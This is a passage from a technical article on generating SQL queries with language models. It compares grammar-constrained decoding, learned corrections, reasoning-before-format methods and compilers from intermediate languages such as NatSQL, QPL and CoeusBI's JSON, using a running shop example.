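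The further check can be one that is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. For SQL, Loula and colleagues used a grammar that allows only column names that exist somewhere in the database, and then checked whether each column belongs to a table in the query. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on Spider's development questions with ten partial queries at a time:

| Method | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
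| No grammar | 53.1% |
| Mask | 55.9% |
| Mask and column check | 58.1% |
| Mask and corrected weights | 59.7% |
| Mask, corrected weights and column check | 61.8% |
| The same with redrawing | 62.0% |

Correcting the weights raised the score 3.8 points above masking alone, but redrawing made no real difference for SQL. Loula and colleagues call the gains from the correction modest across their four tasks and suggest that masking distorts code less than ordinary prose. The weights are also useful in themselves, because their correlation with correctness on the SQL task was 0.81.

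The main drawback is that the model has to write ten queries for every question. A GPU can generate them in parallel, but that takes more memory. The extra checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token in any of the four tasks.

### Learning the correction in advance

In August 2026, Özgü, Wu and colleagues proposed in *The Parser Already Knows* to train a small statistical model, before generation starts, to estimate the chance of a valid ending. Their tool, SHIM, has the language model write 1,000 outputs for a grammar without a mask. At each step it records the parser's state, the half-finished word and the next token, and labels each record by whether the whole output was valid. It trains the small model on these records, using either a logistic regression or a network with two small layers. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the small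 model's estimate.

The estimate takes little computation because it uses information that the masking engine already has. On 12 of 14 grammars for short formulas about binary numbers, the logistic regression brought the outputs closer to the model's own distribution than SynCode's mask did. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output on average, compared with 3.0 for SynCode and 16.6 for ASAp, which the researchers had limited to 100 samples per grammar. SHIM was faster than SynCode because it avoided some of the long detours that a mask can force the model to take.

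The evidence for SQL is limited. Özgü and colleagues used only four questions from Spider. The logistic regression came closer to the model's distribution than SynCode on three of them and did worse on the fourth, the only one with a join. ASAp averaged 80 seconds per query, even after the researchers simplified one of the grammars, while the other methods took less than five. None of these tests measured whether the answers were correct. Because SHIM learns from samples for one grammar, a company with a schema-aware grammar would presumably have to repeat the training when its schema changes.

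### Reasoning before the constrained part

All these corrections improve the choice among valid outputs, but they don't help when the model needs to write out its reasoning before the query. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a grammar that allows only a short final answer also limits how much the model can work out.

*CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for this loss. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, summarise the proof, a model that may write only one of finitely many outputs, with no reasoning, can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can handle. *CRANE* also proves that adding suitable rules to the grammar always restores the model's ability to reason. For SQL, such rules could be as simple as this:

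```
answer    → reasoning QUERY: query
reasoning → any text that does not contain "QUERY:"
```

The model writes its reasoning freely until it produces a marker, and the SQL grammar applies only to what follows. A program then discards everything up to the marker. CRANE lets the model alternate between free and constrained parts in this way, and it improved accuracy by up to 10 points over both plain masking and unconstrained generation on two sets of mathematics and logic problems. Generating the reasoning text takes extra computation.

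Some interfaces require the fixed format from the first token, for example when a model fills in the arguments of a tool. For these cases, Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft with its reasoning, then writes the final output under a mask, with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the required content and format more likely, so the model gives more probability to tokens the mask allows, and the mask alters its distribution less.

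In one example, the model must solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ for $x$ and output a JSON object with a single answer field. The masked model answered 27, which is the intermediate value $2x-1$. The feasible mass was below 0.53 at every token and close to zero at the start, where the model gave most of its probability to ordinary words. With a draft, it correctly answered 14.

Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised the average share of outputs that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 15.2% to 39.0% and Qwen2.5-14B from 86.4% to 95.2%. Part of the gain comes from the extra text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens, drafting still scored higher for all three models they tested, but by 3 to 9 points.

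On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the second pass made the whole run take 13% to 46% longer than masking alone, depending on the model. Across four models, it kept only 73% to 84% of the correct drafts and turned at most 3.3% of the wrong ones into correct outputs.

All these datasets consist of mathematics and logic tasks, so the gains may not carry over to database queries. In Text-to-SQL, the draft could already contain a complete query, and the second pass would mostly have to copy it. That seems easier than condensing a proof into JSON, but a miscopied column or value could still produce a query that runs but returns the wrong result.

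Lee and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the model answers freely and then reformats its answer in a second call. Across 72 combinations of model, task and format, this was significantly more accurate than answering in the format directly in 42 cases and significantly less accurate in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted answer raised accuracy more on average, by 9.2 points compared with 6.8, but lowered it in 11 of the 72 combinations.

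### Teaching validity in training

If a model already gives nearly all its probability to valid tokens, the feasible mass is close to 1 at every step and a mask has almost nothing to distort. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SQLoom*, train a model towards this state. During training, a parser that knows the schema works out which tokens are legal wherever a new keyword, name, operator or bracket begins. The training then minimises

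$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}} = -\sum_{t} \log \alpha_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is again the feasible mass. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the one token in the reference query and lowers all the others, including legal alternatives. This objective moves probability from the illegal tokens to the legal ones as a group. Afterwards the model writes queries without a parser.

Two further objectives train the model on meaning. One contrasts the correct fragment for a phrase with a likely mistake, such as `>= 2` with `> 2` for "at least two". The other teaches the model to change dependent clauses together. For example, if a new join repeats rows, the model may have to change a count to a count of distinct values to avoid errors like the doubled order in the shop. GPT-4 proposes the examples, and a program runs the competing queries on specially generated databases to confirm that their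 results differ.

The method raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 62.9% to 88.7% on Spider's development questions. On BIRD's development questions, the model reached 73.4% without the notes of outside knowledge and 76.8% with them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data gave accuracy 8.8 points lower on Spider's test questions and 10.3 points lower on BIRD. Most of the improvement came from the two objectives about meaning rather than from valid syntax.

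Training took 10.8 hours on one consumer graphics card and 38,000 calls to GPT-4, and each query then takes 0.42 seconds. Only people who can train the model can use the method. Like a good prompt, it makes invalid queries rarer but doesn't rule them out.

### The dispute over formats and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues, brought to prominence the question of whether required formats harm reasoning. According to Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Tam and colleagues tested JSON, XML and YAML and found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to use these formats, and that stricter requirements caused larger losses. The makers of the Outlines engine replied that the paper's prompts and answer parsing were at fault.

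Later experiments support part of that reply. Lee and colleagues found that an answer-extraction program missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup, which made the loss of accuracy look larger than it was. When they used a language model to judge answers to the mathematics problems instead, the loss shrank but did not disappear.

Fan tested how the prompt affects accuracy on 100 hard competition problems. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, another asked for the same details as the JSON format but in prose, and a third asked for the JSON itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7%, 80.7% and 52.5%, in that order. The drop with JSON came mostly from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of the JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the JSON score rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though the limit cut off none of its answers,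 and a higher limit didn't help.

Room for reasoning affects accuracy more than the JSON syntax does. When the JSON had only an answer field, GPT-4o solved 17% of the problems, compared with 56% in free text. Adding a reasoning field raised accuracy to 59%. A developer who has to put a query into JSON should therefore include a reasoning field before the query.

Researchers still disagree about whether asking for a format or applying the mask lowers accuracy. Two studies measured both effects on the same 500 competition problems, using a JSON format with a place for reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models from each study.

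| Model | Study | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reddy and colleagues | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reddy and colleagues | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and colleagues | 84.0% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Lee and colleagues | 84.4% | 77.6% | 71.7% |

Reddy and colleagues blame the mask for the loss of accuracy, but Lee and colleagues blame the prompt, because 36 of the 39 combinations with a significant effect showed it before any mask was applied. On average over all tasks and formats, they attribute a loss of 3.9 points to the prompt and 1.6 to the mask, though for JSON and mathematics the mask lowered accuracy by about six points in each of these two Qwen models.

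Much of the disagreement seems to come from what counts as success without a mask. In Reddy and colleagues' figures for requested JSON, a correct answer counts even if the output isn't valid JSON. When they also required valid JSON, prompting alone gave 40.4% for the 7B model, close to the 43.6% with the mask. The two figures differ by at most 3.4 points for all six of their models. So the mask spoiled few correct answers that would have been valid JSON anyway, as the formula for masked decoding predicts. It mainly prevented correct answers that broke the format. A program that needs valid output could not have used those answers directly, but it could have recovered them with a second pass.

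### Newer and stronger models

Recent commercial models lose much less accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with enforced JSON than in free text. Haiku's result probably differs from Fan's because Lee's format was much simpler, with little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored 88.7% with Fan's long JSON format and 89.3% in free text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

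Fan found a possible loss on harder problems. With JSON, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Neither drop is statistically significant alone. They are significant together (p = 0.024), but Fan combined them only after seeing the results. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it writes its answer, the AIME score with JSON rose to 94.7%. Frontier models that can reason first therefore seem to lose little. However, neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, and Fan requested the formats without using a grammar to enforce them.

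These results also concern formats that only wrap an answer, whereas a SQL grammar describes the answer itself. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their findings to code, and Loula and colleagues' mask did raise accuracy on Spider by almost three points.

Enforcing a custom grammar can still sharply lower a commercial model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but when Lee and colleagues enforced an XML grammar on the competition problems, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Without enforcement, the same XML format lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly on JSON. If so, a model's good performance with JSON is weak evidence of how it will perform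 under a SQL grammar.

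## Having the model write a simpler language and compiling it

Some systems never ask the model for SQL. Instead, the model fills in a short JSON object or writes a few lines of a small formal language, called an intermediate language. An ordinary program, called a compiler, then translates this into the final query. Systems that use JSON do so because commercial models handle it better than unfamiliar grammars. The compiler is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same query.

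### From a JSON object to a query

For the shop, the question about German revenue in March 2026 could become this object:

```json
{
  "measure": "revenue",
  "filters": [
    { "field": "country", "op": "=", "value": "DE" }
  ],
  "period": "2026-03"
}
```

The object contains no tables, joins or date ranges. The compiler takes these from a file of definitions that somebody at the company has written and checked:

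```
measure revenue
  table      orders
  formula    SUM(orders.total)
  condition  orders.status <> 'refunded'
  date       orders.placed_on

field country = customers.country    ('DE' Germany, 'FR' France)
field product = order_items.product

link orders.customer_id   → customers.id   (many orders, one customer)
link order_items.order_id → orders.id      (many lines, one order)
```

The compiler first checks that `revenue` and `country` appear in the definitions and that `2026-03` is a month. If the model had asked for a measure called `amount`, the compiler would stop here and report the unknown name. Otherwise it builds the query piece by piece:

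| Part of the object | What the compiler does | SQL it writes |
|---|---|---|
| `revenue` | Copies the formula and the table | `SELECT SUM(orders.total) FROM orders` |
| `revenue` | Adds the measure's own condition | `WHERE orders.status <> 'refunded'` |
| `country` | Finds the column in `customers` and follows the link from `orders` | `JOIN customers ON customers.id = orders.customer_id` |
| `= DE` | Adds the filter | `AND customers.country = 'DE'` |
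| `2026-03` | Turns the month into a range on the measure's date column | `AND orders.placed_on >= '2026-03-01' AND orders.placed_on < '2026-04-01'` |

Once the compiler puts the pieces in SQL's usual order, the query does the same thing as the correct handwritten one and returns 80.

The model can't leave out the refund condition, because it doesn't write that part of the query. If the company changes its rule, one person edits one line and every later query uses the new rule. But a mistake in that line makes every revenue figure wrong until someone notices.

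The double count came from an unnecessary join to `order_items`. The object cannot specify a join, and the compiler adds one only when a field requires it. Joining `orders` to `customers` cannot duplicate an order because each order has only one customer.

If the manager then asks for revenue from bulbs, the compiler has to use the `product` field in `order_items`. The link shows that an order can have many lines, so the compiler can detect that a plain join might repeat an order's total, and reject the join. A more sophisticated compiler could count each order containing a bulb only once, but that would return 80, the value of Anna's whole order, when the bulbs brought in only 20. The company needs a second measure for such questions that adds up quantity times price over the lines of unrefunded orders.

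### SemQL, NatSQL and QPL

Researchers first used intermediate languages to help small neural networks with SQL, which requires details that questions rarely mention. Guo, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Complex Text-to-SQL in Cross-Domain Database with Intermediate Representation*, give the example of a question asking for students with a grade above 5 and at least two friends. The SQL has to group the rows by student number, which the question doesn't mention. Their language, SemQL, leaves out the `FROM`, `JOIN`, `GROUP BY` and `HAVING` clauses, and the compiler adds them by rule.

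To restore the joins, the compiler treats the schema as a graph, with a point for each table and a line for each foreign key (a column that refers to another table). It finds the shortest path that connects all the tables in the SemQL query and joins every table on that path. This works only if the schema declares all its foreign keys, which was true for more than 95% of Spider's training examples.

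The rule also fails when a question depends on a table from which it needs no column. For "Which customers have placed an order?", the SemQL query would mention only `customers.name`, and the compiler would list every customer, including any who have never ordered. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural SQL*, estimate that about 5% of Spider's queries have this problem. Their language, NatSQL, has a special condition for such joins. It also removes nested queries. For example, "How many customers have never had a refund?" looks roughly like this in the three languages:

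```
SQL      SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN
           (SELECT customer_id FROM orders WHERE status = 'refunded')

SemQL    SELECT count(customers.*) WHERE customers.id NOT IN
           (SELECT orders.customer_id WHERE orders.status = 'refunded')

NatSQL   SELECT count(customers.*) WHERE @ NOT IN orders.*
           AND orders.status = 'refunded'
```

The `@` in NatSQL stands for a column that the compiler has to find. It looks first for a foreign key between the two tables, then for columns with the same name, and then uses the two primary keys. With the shop's foreign key in place, it produces the SQL above, which returns 1 because only Ben has never had a refund. Without a declared foreign key, the compiler would pair `customers.id` with `orders.id` because the names match. This wrong guess would make the query compare customer numbers with order numbers and return 2,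 without raising an error.

NatSQL also removes set operators such as `INTERSECT`, which keeps only the rows that two queries have in common. In one example, a user asks for films with more than five actors and fewer than three copies in the inventory. The two counts come from different tables, so the reference SQL runs two queries and intersects them. In NatSQL, the model writes a single query that combines the two conditions with `and`.

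Gan and colleagues trained existing models to write each language and compared the resulting queries with Spider's reference queries clause by clause. A model called GNN matched 47.5% of them when it wrote SQL, 51.6% with SemQL and 53.8% with NatSQL. RAT-SQL, a stronger model, scored 62.7% with its usual format (SQL without the join conditions), 64.4% with NatSQL and 58.4% with SemQL.

The likely reason is that SemQL cannot express some of the queries. When Gan and colleagues translated the reference queries into each language and back, 86.2% came back correct with SemQL and 93.3% with NatSQL. RAT-SQL could presumably have written some of the queries that SemQL lost correctly in its own format. The incomplete SQL grammar harmed the larger Qwen models for the same reason.

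Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, break a query into small steps instead of leaving parts out. Their language, QPL, has nine operators, which they adapted from the plans that Microsoft's SQL Server makes before it runs a query. In simplified notation, the revenue query has four steps:

```
#1 = Scan orders: keep unrefunded orders from March 2026
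#2 = Scan customers: keep country 'DE'
#3 = Join #1 and #2 where #1.customer_id = #2.id
#4 = Aggregate #3: sum of total
```

Each step produces a table that later steps can use. The compiler turns each step into a named subquery, so the SQL has the same structure and a person can run the steps one at a time. Eyal and colleagues also combined QPL with PICARD, writing a QPL parser that PICARD used to block invalid tokens.

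*Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that QPL can express over 99% of Spider's queries. Models wrote QPL about as accurately as SQL overall, and more accurately when the queries were highly complex. In a user study by Eyal and colleagues, software engineers who were not SQL experts failed to tell whether a complex SQL query matched its question in about 66% of cases. Non-experts found wrong queries more easily in QPL. But the model still chooses the tables, joins and conditions. If it leaves the refund condition out of step 1, the compiler produces a valid query that returns 280.

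The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and most were trained for the task. Today's models have little trouble writing `GROUP BY` clauses or nested queries, so ease of writing is no longer a strong reason to use an intermediate language.

### text2ql and Memelang

A newer reason to have the model write a simpler language is to support several query languages at once. In *text2ql* (Kumar, 2026), the model fills in an object with fields for the main table, columns, filters, joins and sorting. One program turns the object into SQL, and another turns it into GraphQL, a language for requesting data from web services. Kumar estimates that a third program, for the graph query language Cypher, would take about 150 lines.

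The evidence for its accuracy is thin. Kumar tested GPT-4o-mini on 50 questions each from Spider and BIRD. Having the model fill in the object as JSON raised the share of exact matches by two percentage points, or one question per benchmark, compared with ordinary text output.

text2ql can also fill in the object without a language model, by matching words in the question against lists of table names, column names and synonyms. Kumar reports an execution accuracy of 100% for this mode. Yet only 32% of its Spider queries and 52% of its BIRD queries had the same structure as the reference, and Kumar acknowledges that it fails on questions that need a nested query. The 100% therefore probably means only that every query ran.

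When the model's output fails validation, text2ql substitutes the query from the word-matching mode. As a result, it reports no errors, but the user may get a wrong answer that looks normal instead of an error.

Holt (2025), in *Memelang*, aims for the shortest possible text. Each part of a Memelang query has a place for a table, a column and a value, in that order. Here is a query for the total and status of every order above 100:

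```
orders total >100;status _;;
```

The second part omits the table, so the compiler carries `orders` over from the first, and the underscore accepts any value. The compiler then writes this:

```sql
SELECT t0.total, t0.status FROM orders AS t0 WHERE t0.total > 100;
```

Memelang has no brackets to balance, and a parser can read it in a single pass, which would suit grammar-constrained decoding. The language deliberately excludes arbitrary nesting. The model still chooses which columns to join, so it could double-count Anna's order in Memelang as easily as in SQL. Holt gives no accuracy measurements. Training data presumably contains almost no Memelang, so models have to learn it from the prompt, whereas every current model can write JSON well.

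### Semantic layers and CoeusBI

The shop's file of definitions is a small semantic layer, a shared description of a company's metrics, fields and links that sits between the database and the people or programs that query it. *CoeusBI* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Snowflake Cortex Analyst, Databricks Genie and Google BigQuery with Gemini among the commercial products that use a semantic layer. Companies mostly write the definitions by hand.

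CoeusBI answers data questions for thousands of employees at the Chinese technology company Baidu. It uses a language model to read the schema and any internal documentation, then write views that join the necessary tables in advance. A view is a stored query that other queries can use like a table.

For each question, a program selects one view and its relevant columns, and a model fills in a JSON object with fields for the measures, the columns to group by, filters, the time range and the type of chart. Comparing a figure with the previous week would take a nested query in SQL, but the model only adds "-1 week" to the `comparison` field. Follow-up questions are also simple. If a user who asked about the number of video plays now wants playing time, the model replaces one measure in the previous object.

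A view that joins `orders` to `order_items` would bring back the double count. CoeusBI solves a similar problem with "virtual columns", which are measures whose formulas are part of the view. Baidu counts daily active users by counting distinct user IDs, and if the model leaves out `DISTINCT`, the query counts the same person several times. With a virtual column, an expert writes the formula once, including `DISTINCT`, and every query for daily active users then uses it.

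Lian and colleagues tested CoeusBI on 171 questions from four of Baidu's business lines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, it answered 86.5% correctly, compared with 59.1% for the best of four other systems. If a result differed from the reference, three database administrators reviewed it, and it counted as correct if at least two accepted it. CoeusBI also had more built-in information about Baidu's terminology than the other systems, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the intermediate language.

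A test on BIRD's development questions shows more clearly how much each part contributes. The full system scored 71.4%, or 70.6% when it used a model called XiYanSQL-QwenCoder. When that model wrote the SQL directly, the score fell to 62.8%, so the intermediate language added about eight points. Removing the views and the column selection lowered the score to 23.7%. The views are essential to the design because the JSON object has no field for joins, and by Lian and colleagues' count, 77% of these questions need one.

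The compiler also meant that accuracy barely depended on the choice of database. CoeusBI scored 86.5% on ClickHouse, the database that Baidu uses for these questions, and 87.1% when Lian and colleagues moved the data to SQLite. XiYan-SQL, which writes SQL directly, scored 42.7% on ClickHouse and 49.1% on SQLite.

Writing definitions by hand is slow. Three analysts needed almost eight hours to write views for one small BIRD database, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed two minutes. When GPT-5.5 wrote SQL for that database, it scored 75.95% without views, 77.22% with the analysts' views and 81.65% with DeepSeek's. This is one of the few results with a recent frontier model, but it covers a single database and tests views without the JSON object. A model also can't infer an undocumented rule when it writes views, so somebody would still have to supply the one about refunds.

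### Direct queries, JSON and agents compared

Direct generation has an advantage with SQL because models have seen so much of it. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared the methods on CPGQL, a language that models rarely see. CPGQL is the query language of Joern, a tool that turns a program's source code into a graph. Developers can search the graph for security problems, such as user input that reaches a database unchecked. CPGQL queries chain commands together in the style of the programming language Scala.

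In the direct method, the model received a syntax reference and examples and wrote a CPGQL query. In the JSON method, it filled in a JSON object, choosing from five query types, ten output columns and three kinds of start or end point, and a program called a mapper converted the object into CPGQL. In one example, a user wants to trace how input reaches the database query in a method called `processOrder`. The model names `processOrder` as the source and `execute` as the destination, so it still has to know that Java programs usually query a database by calling `execute`. The third method was an agent that called search tools for up to ten steps and then wrote an answer. All three methods allowed retries after certain errors.

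Narasimhan wrote 20 tasks about two Java projects and gave each to four open models, three times per method. An answer counted as right if it matched the result of a correct query on the same code. Each percentage in the table is out of 60 trials.

| Model | Direct: ran | Direct: right | JSON: ran | JSON: right | Agent: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.3% | 43.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
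| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 30.0% | 100% | 55.0% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 31.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

Nearly every direct query ran, but more than half returned the wrong result. JSON raised the large models' scores by 15 and 25 points.

For the small models, JSON gained only two or three trials out of 60. Their objects often broke the schema, for example with an invalid field, and so never reached the mapper. The JSON queries that did run were right 54% of the time for Qwen and 66% for Llama, about as often as for the large models. Enforcing the JSON Schema during generation might therefore help small models considerably, though perhaps less than these figures suggest, because the models may have broken the schema mainly on the harder tasks.

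Almost all of Qwen 72B's improvement came from tasks that trace data through a program, where its correct answers rose from 7 to 15 out of 21 trials. The JSON object has separate fields for the source and the destination, which are most of what such a task requires. On tasks that combine tracing with other conditions, each method was right in 8 of 18 trials. Narasimhan suggests that JSON makes writing code more like choosing from a list, but the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

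The agent did worst, although with Qwen 72B it used on average eight times as many tokens as the JSON method and took 32 seconds per task instead of less than five. It never solved a task that the JSON method did not also solve at least once. Technical failures spoiled 36 of Llama 70B's 60 agent trials, so Narasimhan excluded that result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a program compared its written answer with Joern's raw output. Accepting partly correct answers raised Qwen 72B's score to 35%. All four models date from 2024, and current models are much better at multi-step work, so the agent's low scores are probably out of date.

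The study is small. At a temperature of zero, a model tends to give the same answer each time, so three repetitions of 20 tasks provide much less evidence than 60 different tasks would. Qwen 72B solved 13 tasks at least once with JSON and 10 with direct queries, so three tasks account for much of the difference.

Narasimhan also wrote the mapper to cover every task in the benchmark. Real users would ask some questions that the mapper can't express, and the JSON method would fail on all of them. Even with complete coverage, Qwen 72B never solved seven of the 20 tasks with any method.

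### A valid query for a misunderstood request

A correct compiler with up-to-date definitions turns every object it accepts into a query with valid syntax and real names. The query can still time out or divide by zero. It can also answer the wrong question, because the compiler receives only the object. If the manager asks "How much did we sell to Germany in March?" and the model chooses a measure called `units_sold`, the compiler produces a query that returns 6, for two lamps and four bulbs.

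*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such misunderstandings occur, using 405 what-if questions about business data, such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 translated each question into a JSON specification, and a compiler turned the specification into an interactive chart with controls.

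Of the 1,215 specifications, 637 (52.42%) were right on the first attempt. Only 58 of the 578 wrong ones failed to compile. The other 520 produced a working chart of the wrong analysis. In one case, the question was about raising a score by 0.5, but the specification set it to 0.5. In another, the user asked about the most important variables, and the model wrote -5 instead of 5, so the chart showed the least important ones.

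The real rate of correct specifications would probably be lower. Before the models wrote the specifications, the researchers reviewed cases where a model and the human coders disagreed about the type of analysis, and chose the better label. They also extended the language when they found questions it couldn't express.

Errors in a specification are easier to locate than errors in code. When a person identified the kind of error and the model received instructions and examples for fixing it, the number of wrong specifications fell from 578 to 238, raising the share of correct ones to 80.42%. Some repairs introduced new errors because the model also changed neighbouring fields. Without human help, models were poor at identifying the kind of error in a specification.

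In a separate experiment, models wrote the code for the whole interface directly. GPT-5 failed to produce a working interface for 20.7% of 150 questions, GPT-4o for 44.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 17.3%. The 52.42% measures different failures, so comparing it with these rates doesn't show which method is more accurate.

One case does show how a compiler can prevent an error. The question was how much two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales to pass $950,000, counting only weeks with few impressions from affiliate sites. GPT-5's interface reported that the target was out of reach, with a maximum of $933,027. Its code had not applied the restriction on weeks when training the prediction model, and had tried only a few, widely spaced increases. The compiled version found increases that led to predicted sales of $1,253,612. The compiler always applies such a restriction before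 training, as the shop's compiler always excludes refunds.

A short specification also gives the user something to check. The shop could show "revenue, Germany, March 2026" above the answer, and a manager who saw "units sold" there instead of "revenue" would notice the mistake without knowing SQL. CoeusBI displays the measures and groupings behind each answer for this purpose. Gathani and colleagues did not test whether ordinary users can find errors in their specifications, which are much longer than the shop's.

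### Questions the language cannot express

An intermediate language is reliable because it leaves things out, so some questions have no correct translation. For example, the shop's manager might ask how much revenue came from German customers who have never returned anything. The correct answer is zero, because Anna is the only German customer and she returned a desk. But the shop's JSON format has no filter for "never". If the system requires a valid object, the model will probably drop the condition, and the query will return 80.

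The format therefore needs a way to decline. The simplest is an extra field in which the model lists any part of the question that it couldn't express:

```json
{ "unsupported": "customers who have never returned anything" }
```

If this field contains anything, the program passes the question to a person instead of compiling the rest. The model may still leave the field empty when it should fill it in, so the test questions should include some that the language can't express.

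CoeusBI handled 95.3% of production queries from start to finish, meaning that it expressed and ran them, though some will have returned wrong answers. The other 4.7% went to experts. These included questions that the language couldn't express and cases where the system chose the wrong view or had a technical fault. The language lacks most kinds of nested query and advanced calculations such as moving averages. Baidu's experts write the missing queries by hand, and the system uses them to create new views and virtual columns, so its coverage grows with use. A company without such experts would have to leave these questions unanswered.

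How much the gaps matter depends on how well the model writes SQL. Let $c$ be the share of questions that the language can express, $a$ the accuracy on those questions, and $s$ the accuracy of direct SQL on all questions. If every question outside the language counts as a failure, the intermediate language gives more right answers only when

$$c \cdot a > s$$

If the simpler language covers 95% of questions and the model gets 60% right in direct SQL, accuracy on the covered questions has to exceed 63% to beat direct SQL. If the model gets 90% right in direct SQL, it has to exceed 94.7%. Gaps in the language therefore lose more correct answers when the model is better, as RAT-SQL's loss with SemQL already suggested. But the formula counts a declined question the same as a wrong answer, and for a financial report, declining is much better than answering wrongly.

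### Choosing between a full grammar and an intermediate language

The best way to judge whether an intermediate language is practical is to take a few hundred past questions from the company's log and try to express each with a short list of measures, fields and filters. If nearly all of them fit, as they apparently did at Baidu, the approach is practical. If many need a new kind of calculation, the list of definitions will keep growing until it is as complicated as SQL, and a schema-aware grammar for full SQL is the better choice.

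An intermediate language is most useful where a company has fixed rules for calculating its figures, because a grammar for SQL can't require the refund condition in revenue queries without also requiring it in others. It also suits users who can't read SQL, companies with several kinds of database, and rare query languages such as CPGQL. It is less useful to analysts who explore data and can read SQL, because its limits hinder them more and they benefit less from its safeguards.

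The two techniques also differ in upkeep. A program can rebuild a schema-aware grammar whenever a column changes, but people have to agree on what counts as revenue and keep the definition current. Kumar estimates that configuring up to 20 tables in text2ql takes one to two hours, including names and synonyms but not the time needed to agree on what a metric means. JSON is technically easier to use because the major providers can enforce a JSON Schema, while only some accept a custom grammar.

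None of these studies compares JSON with direct SQL on the strongest models of late 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes in SQL, so JSON's accuracy advantage is probably smaller, except where the answer depends on a rule that only the company knows. A company can put such a rule in the prompt and let a strong model write SQL, which takes less work to build, but then the model has to apply the rule correctly every time.

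Many companies will need both methods. Questions about defined metrics can go through the compiler, and the rest can go to a model that writes SQL directly, perhaps constrained by a grammar. The interface should mark which answers came from SQL the model wrote directly, because a manager who trusts the compiled revenue figures could otherwise assume that the refund rule applies to every answer.

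## How queries that run give wrong answers

A schema-aware grammar for the shop has to allow both the query for German revenue in March, which returns 80, and the same query with `'FR'` in place of `'DE'`, which returns 90, because the manager may want either figure. Such a grammar can't stop the model from writing the French query when the manager asks about Germany.

### Why a valid query can still be wrong

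A grammar determines which queries are permitted, regardless of the question. The question affects only the probabilities the model gives to those queries.

If two questions about the same database have different right answers, a useful grammar must permit a correct query for each, and each query is wrong for the other question. With a thousand questions whose right answers all differ, the grammar permits at least 999 wrong queries for each. This holds for any set of permitted queries fixed before the question arrives, so it applies to JSON formats and logical conditions like those in SEM-CTRL as well as to context-free grammars. These constraints don't help the model choose among the permitted queries, though a better model will choose better.

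One reply is that rules can cover much more than names. A developer who knows the shop could add three:

1. A condition on `country` must use `'DE'` or `'FR'`.
2. A query that joins `order_items` must not add up `orders.total`.
3. A query that adds up `orders.total` must leave out refunded orders.

All three exclude queries that would run and return a wrong figure. The table applies them to seven mistakes in the revenue query.

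| Mistake | Result instead of 80 | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| `'Germany'` instead of `'DE'` | NULL | Yes, by rule 1 |
| Unneeded join to `order_items` | 160 | Yes, by rule 2 |
| No refund condition | 280 | Yes, by rule 3 |
| `'FR'` instead of `'DE'` | 90 | No |
| No country condition | 170 | No |
| `COUNT(*)` instead of `SUM(o.total)` | 1 | No |
| February's dates instead of March's | NULL | No |

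The four wrong queries that get through each correctly answer a different question from the one asked. For example, 170 is the revenue from all customers. A rule that blocked these queries would also block them when someone did ask those questions.

The third rule already causes this kind of problem. If the manager asks how much the shop refunded in March, the correct query adds up `orders.total` for refunded orders and returns 200, but the rule forbids it. Whether refunds belong in the sum depends on the question. A compiler with a measure called `revenue` avoids the problem only if the model picks the right measure.

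A more ambitious system could derive the rules from each question. A program would find "German" and "March" in the text and require the matching conditions, which would block most of the remaining mistakes. But the program would have to translate the question into conditions, and it can get that wrong, just as TeCoD can pick the wrong template. Rules are still useful for catching results that no sensible question would ask for, such as the doubled total.

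### How often wrong queries run

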